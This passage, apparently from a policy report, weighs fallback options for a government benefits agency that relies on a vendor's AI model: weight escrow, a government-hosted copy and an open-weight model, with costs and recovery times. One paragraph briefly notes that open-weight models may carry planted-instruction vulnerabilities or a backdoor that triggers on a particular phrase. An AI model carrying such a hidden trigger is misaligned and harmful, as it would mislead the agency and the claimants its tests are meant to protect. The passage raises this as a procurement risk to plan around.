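- Retirement is harder, because vendors retire models every year. A narrower event would be a retirement in which no successor has passed the agency's tests by the shutdown date.
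- A dispute is harder still. The vendor may say it stopped service because the agency broke the contract, and escrow agreements commonly let the supplier object before release. The agency would need an arbitrator who can decide within days.
- An order from the agency's own government can't usefully be a release event. The ban on Anthropic's technology would have covered a copy of Claude from an escrow agent too.

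Somebody also has to check that the deposit works. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, can show that nobody has altered the deposit since the vendor made it, but it can't show whether the vendor left out a necessary part, such as the image encoder. The only convincing test is to load everything onto computers with no connection to the vendor, run the agency's 610 test claims and compare the answers with those from the live service, allowing for the normal variation between runs. For each model the agency adopts, the vendor would have to make a new deposit and the tester would have to repeat the check.

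Each test also exposes the weights to more people and machines. A 2024 report by RAND, a research organization, listed 38 ways to attack the security of model weights. Encrypting the weights reduces the risk while they are in storage. The vendor could split the decryption key into three parts, keep one, and give the others to the agency and the arbitrator. Any two parts would unlock the weights, so the agency couldn't open them alone, and the vendor couldn't block a release that the arbitrator had approved.

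If the objection period takes two weeks, setting up the system another two, and testing and security approval six, the benefits agency waits ten weeks while 200,000 claims arrive. A cloud provider that already serves the model could get it running much faster, since it has the chips, software and staff. A clause that lets the cloud provider keep serving the model for six months after a release event might therefore be more useful to an agency than a deposit in a vault. The vendor would have to agree to this in its own contract with the cloud provider.

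### A fixed copy on government computers

The government can also take its copy of the model when the contract begins. Anthropic's models already run this way on defense systems, and the court record showed that the company can't alter or shut down a deployed copy. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Google offers Gemini on machines that a customer can keep in its own data center, disconnected from the internet.

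A fixed copy protects the agency from unannounced changes to the weights, the vendor's outages and the vendor's decision to retire the model. But the agency may use the copy only for as long as the license allows. If the license ends with the contract, the agency must stop using the model then, even though the copy would still run. The license should state how long the agency may keep using the model after the contract ends, and whether another contractor may operate and repair the system.

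The copy also becomes outdated. Its weights contain no information about events after training, although the benefits agency can supply new rules through its search tool. Attackers discover new ways to manipulate old models, and the agency can respond only with filters and instructions unless the vendor supplies a new version. The serving software needs security patches, and the agency has to rerun its test suite after each one because a patch can alter the model's answers. Refusals trained into the weights also remain.

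An agency that keeps running an old model also misses the improvements in newer ones. If the agency handles 20,000 claims a week, and its copy sorts 95 percent correctly while a newer model would sort 97 percent, the copy misroutes 400 more claims a week. A fixed copy is therefore most useful for several months while the agency moves to a replacement, or in a classified network where stability matters more.

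### An open-weight fallback

An agency can download an open-weight model's weights and keep them, so it doesn't need the vendor to agree to a release. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Vendors often retire models after 12 to 16 months, so by the time a closed model is retired, a good open-weight model may match its general ability.

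General ability may not carry over to disability claims, so the agency still has to run its own tests. Suppose the open model sorts 92 percent of claims correctly instead of 95 percent, and so misroutes 600 more of the 20,000 claims that arrive each week. That would make it a poor permanent replacement, but still better in an outage than leaving all the claims to too few people.

The larger difficulty is that the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. In early 2025, the Navy and NASA told staff not to use DeepSeek, partly because of concern about where their data would go. Running the model on government computers largely removes that concern, but any behavior trained into the weights remains, including the vulnerability to planted instructions that CAISI found. A developer could also train a model to misbehave only when its input contains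 a particular phrase, which ordinary tests would be unlikely to include.

American companies publish open-weight models too. OpenAI released two in August 2025, and the larger, gpt-oss-120b, runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. It accepts only text, so the benefits agency would need another program to read its scanned forms.

The GSA clause has become less strict about open models, but its exception leaves out the most capable ones. The March draft banned components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities", which the Coalition for Government Procurement (2026) called impractical because even American companies rely on open-source components from developers around the world. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final text exempts fully open models and open-source components from the foreign-control flow-down, but not open-weight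 models.

DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss are both open-weight, so a contractor that builds a fallback on either has to deal with the foreign-control terms, though this should be much easier with gpt-oss. The exception for fully open models removes a duty to pass terms down, but it may not excuse the main contractor from meeting them.

ACT | The App Association (2026) asked GSA to exempt open-weight developers that don't host a service, and the final clause in effect does so. If the benefits agency's contractor runs gpt-oss on its own machines, OpenAI never handles government data, so it doesn't have to accept the clause.

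Will reports that more than 230 companies signed a July letter defending open-weight models, partly by arguing that they help users avoid lock-in to a single provider. The signatories included OpenAI and Google, whose main products are closed. Nvidia, which promoted the letter in its comments to GSA, has an interest in the argument because it sells chips to people who run models themselves. The argument about lock-in is still right if the agency has tested the open model before needing it.

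### Vendors' objections to releasing weights

The risk of theft makes vendors wary of deep audits. That risk is greater when a customer keeps a readable copy of the weights, and the vendor couldn't withdraw a stolen copy. This is a strong reason not to give a current frontier model to a benefits agency with five engineers. It is a weaker reason for a model near retirement if public open-weight models already match it, though an old model may still reveal methods the vendor uses in new ones.

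Vendors can also deliver a model without letting the agency read the weights. A machine with a trusted execution environment can decrypt and run the model inside the protected part of its chips. The agency would control when the machine runs. But it gains very little independence if the machine needs a new key from the vendor every month, so the contract should require a key that lasts as long as the license.

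Vendors also object that they couldn't see misuse or add new safeguards once a copy was outside their control. This is true, and Anthropic accepted much the same loss of control on defense systems. The contract can still forbid certain uses and require the agency to keep logs for an outside inspector. If a model has serious hacking or biological abilities, the vendor could reasonably insist that only a secure government laboratory or an approved cloud provider run the copy.

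### Choosing a fallback

The estimates below are for the benefits agency. They use the $1.4 million yearly running cost from above and assume $100,000 a year for storing or testing a model on standby.

| | Yearly cost | Speed of recovery | Security | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | $100,000 on standby; $1.4 million if released | About ten weeks | One more copy to protect from theft | Same model, if the deposit is complete |
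| Government-hosted copy | $1.4 million | Hours | Claims stay on government systems; the agency must patch them | Same model, but it ages |
| Open-weight fallback | $100,000 on standby; up to $1.4 million in use | Days if already tested and authorized, otherwise months | No secret weights to steal; origin may be a problem | Usually somewhat lower |

For most civilian work, the open-weight fallback is the best value because it costs $100,000 a year, allows recovery within days and needs no vendor's consent. The benefits agency should choose a model whose origin its security officials will accept, even if a Chinese model scores slightly higher, and rerun the tests whenever a better model appears.

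A hosted copy makes more sense where a few days without the model would be dangerous, as in some military work, or where several agencies can share the cost. If ten agencies shared the five engineers and each paid for its own chips, the benefits agency's bill would fall from $1.4 million to about $520,000 a year. Escrow suits the rarer case where only one model meets the agency's needs and the agency can go ten weeks without it. The agency should negotiate the release events before it signs, while the vendor is still trying to win the contract.
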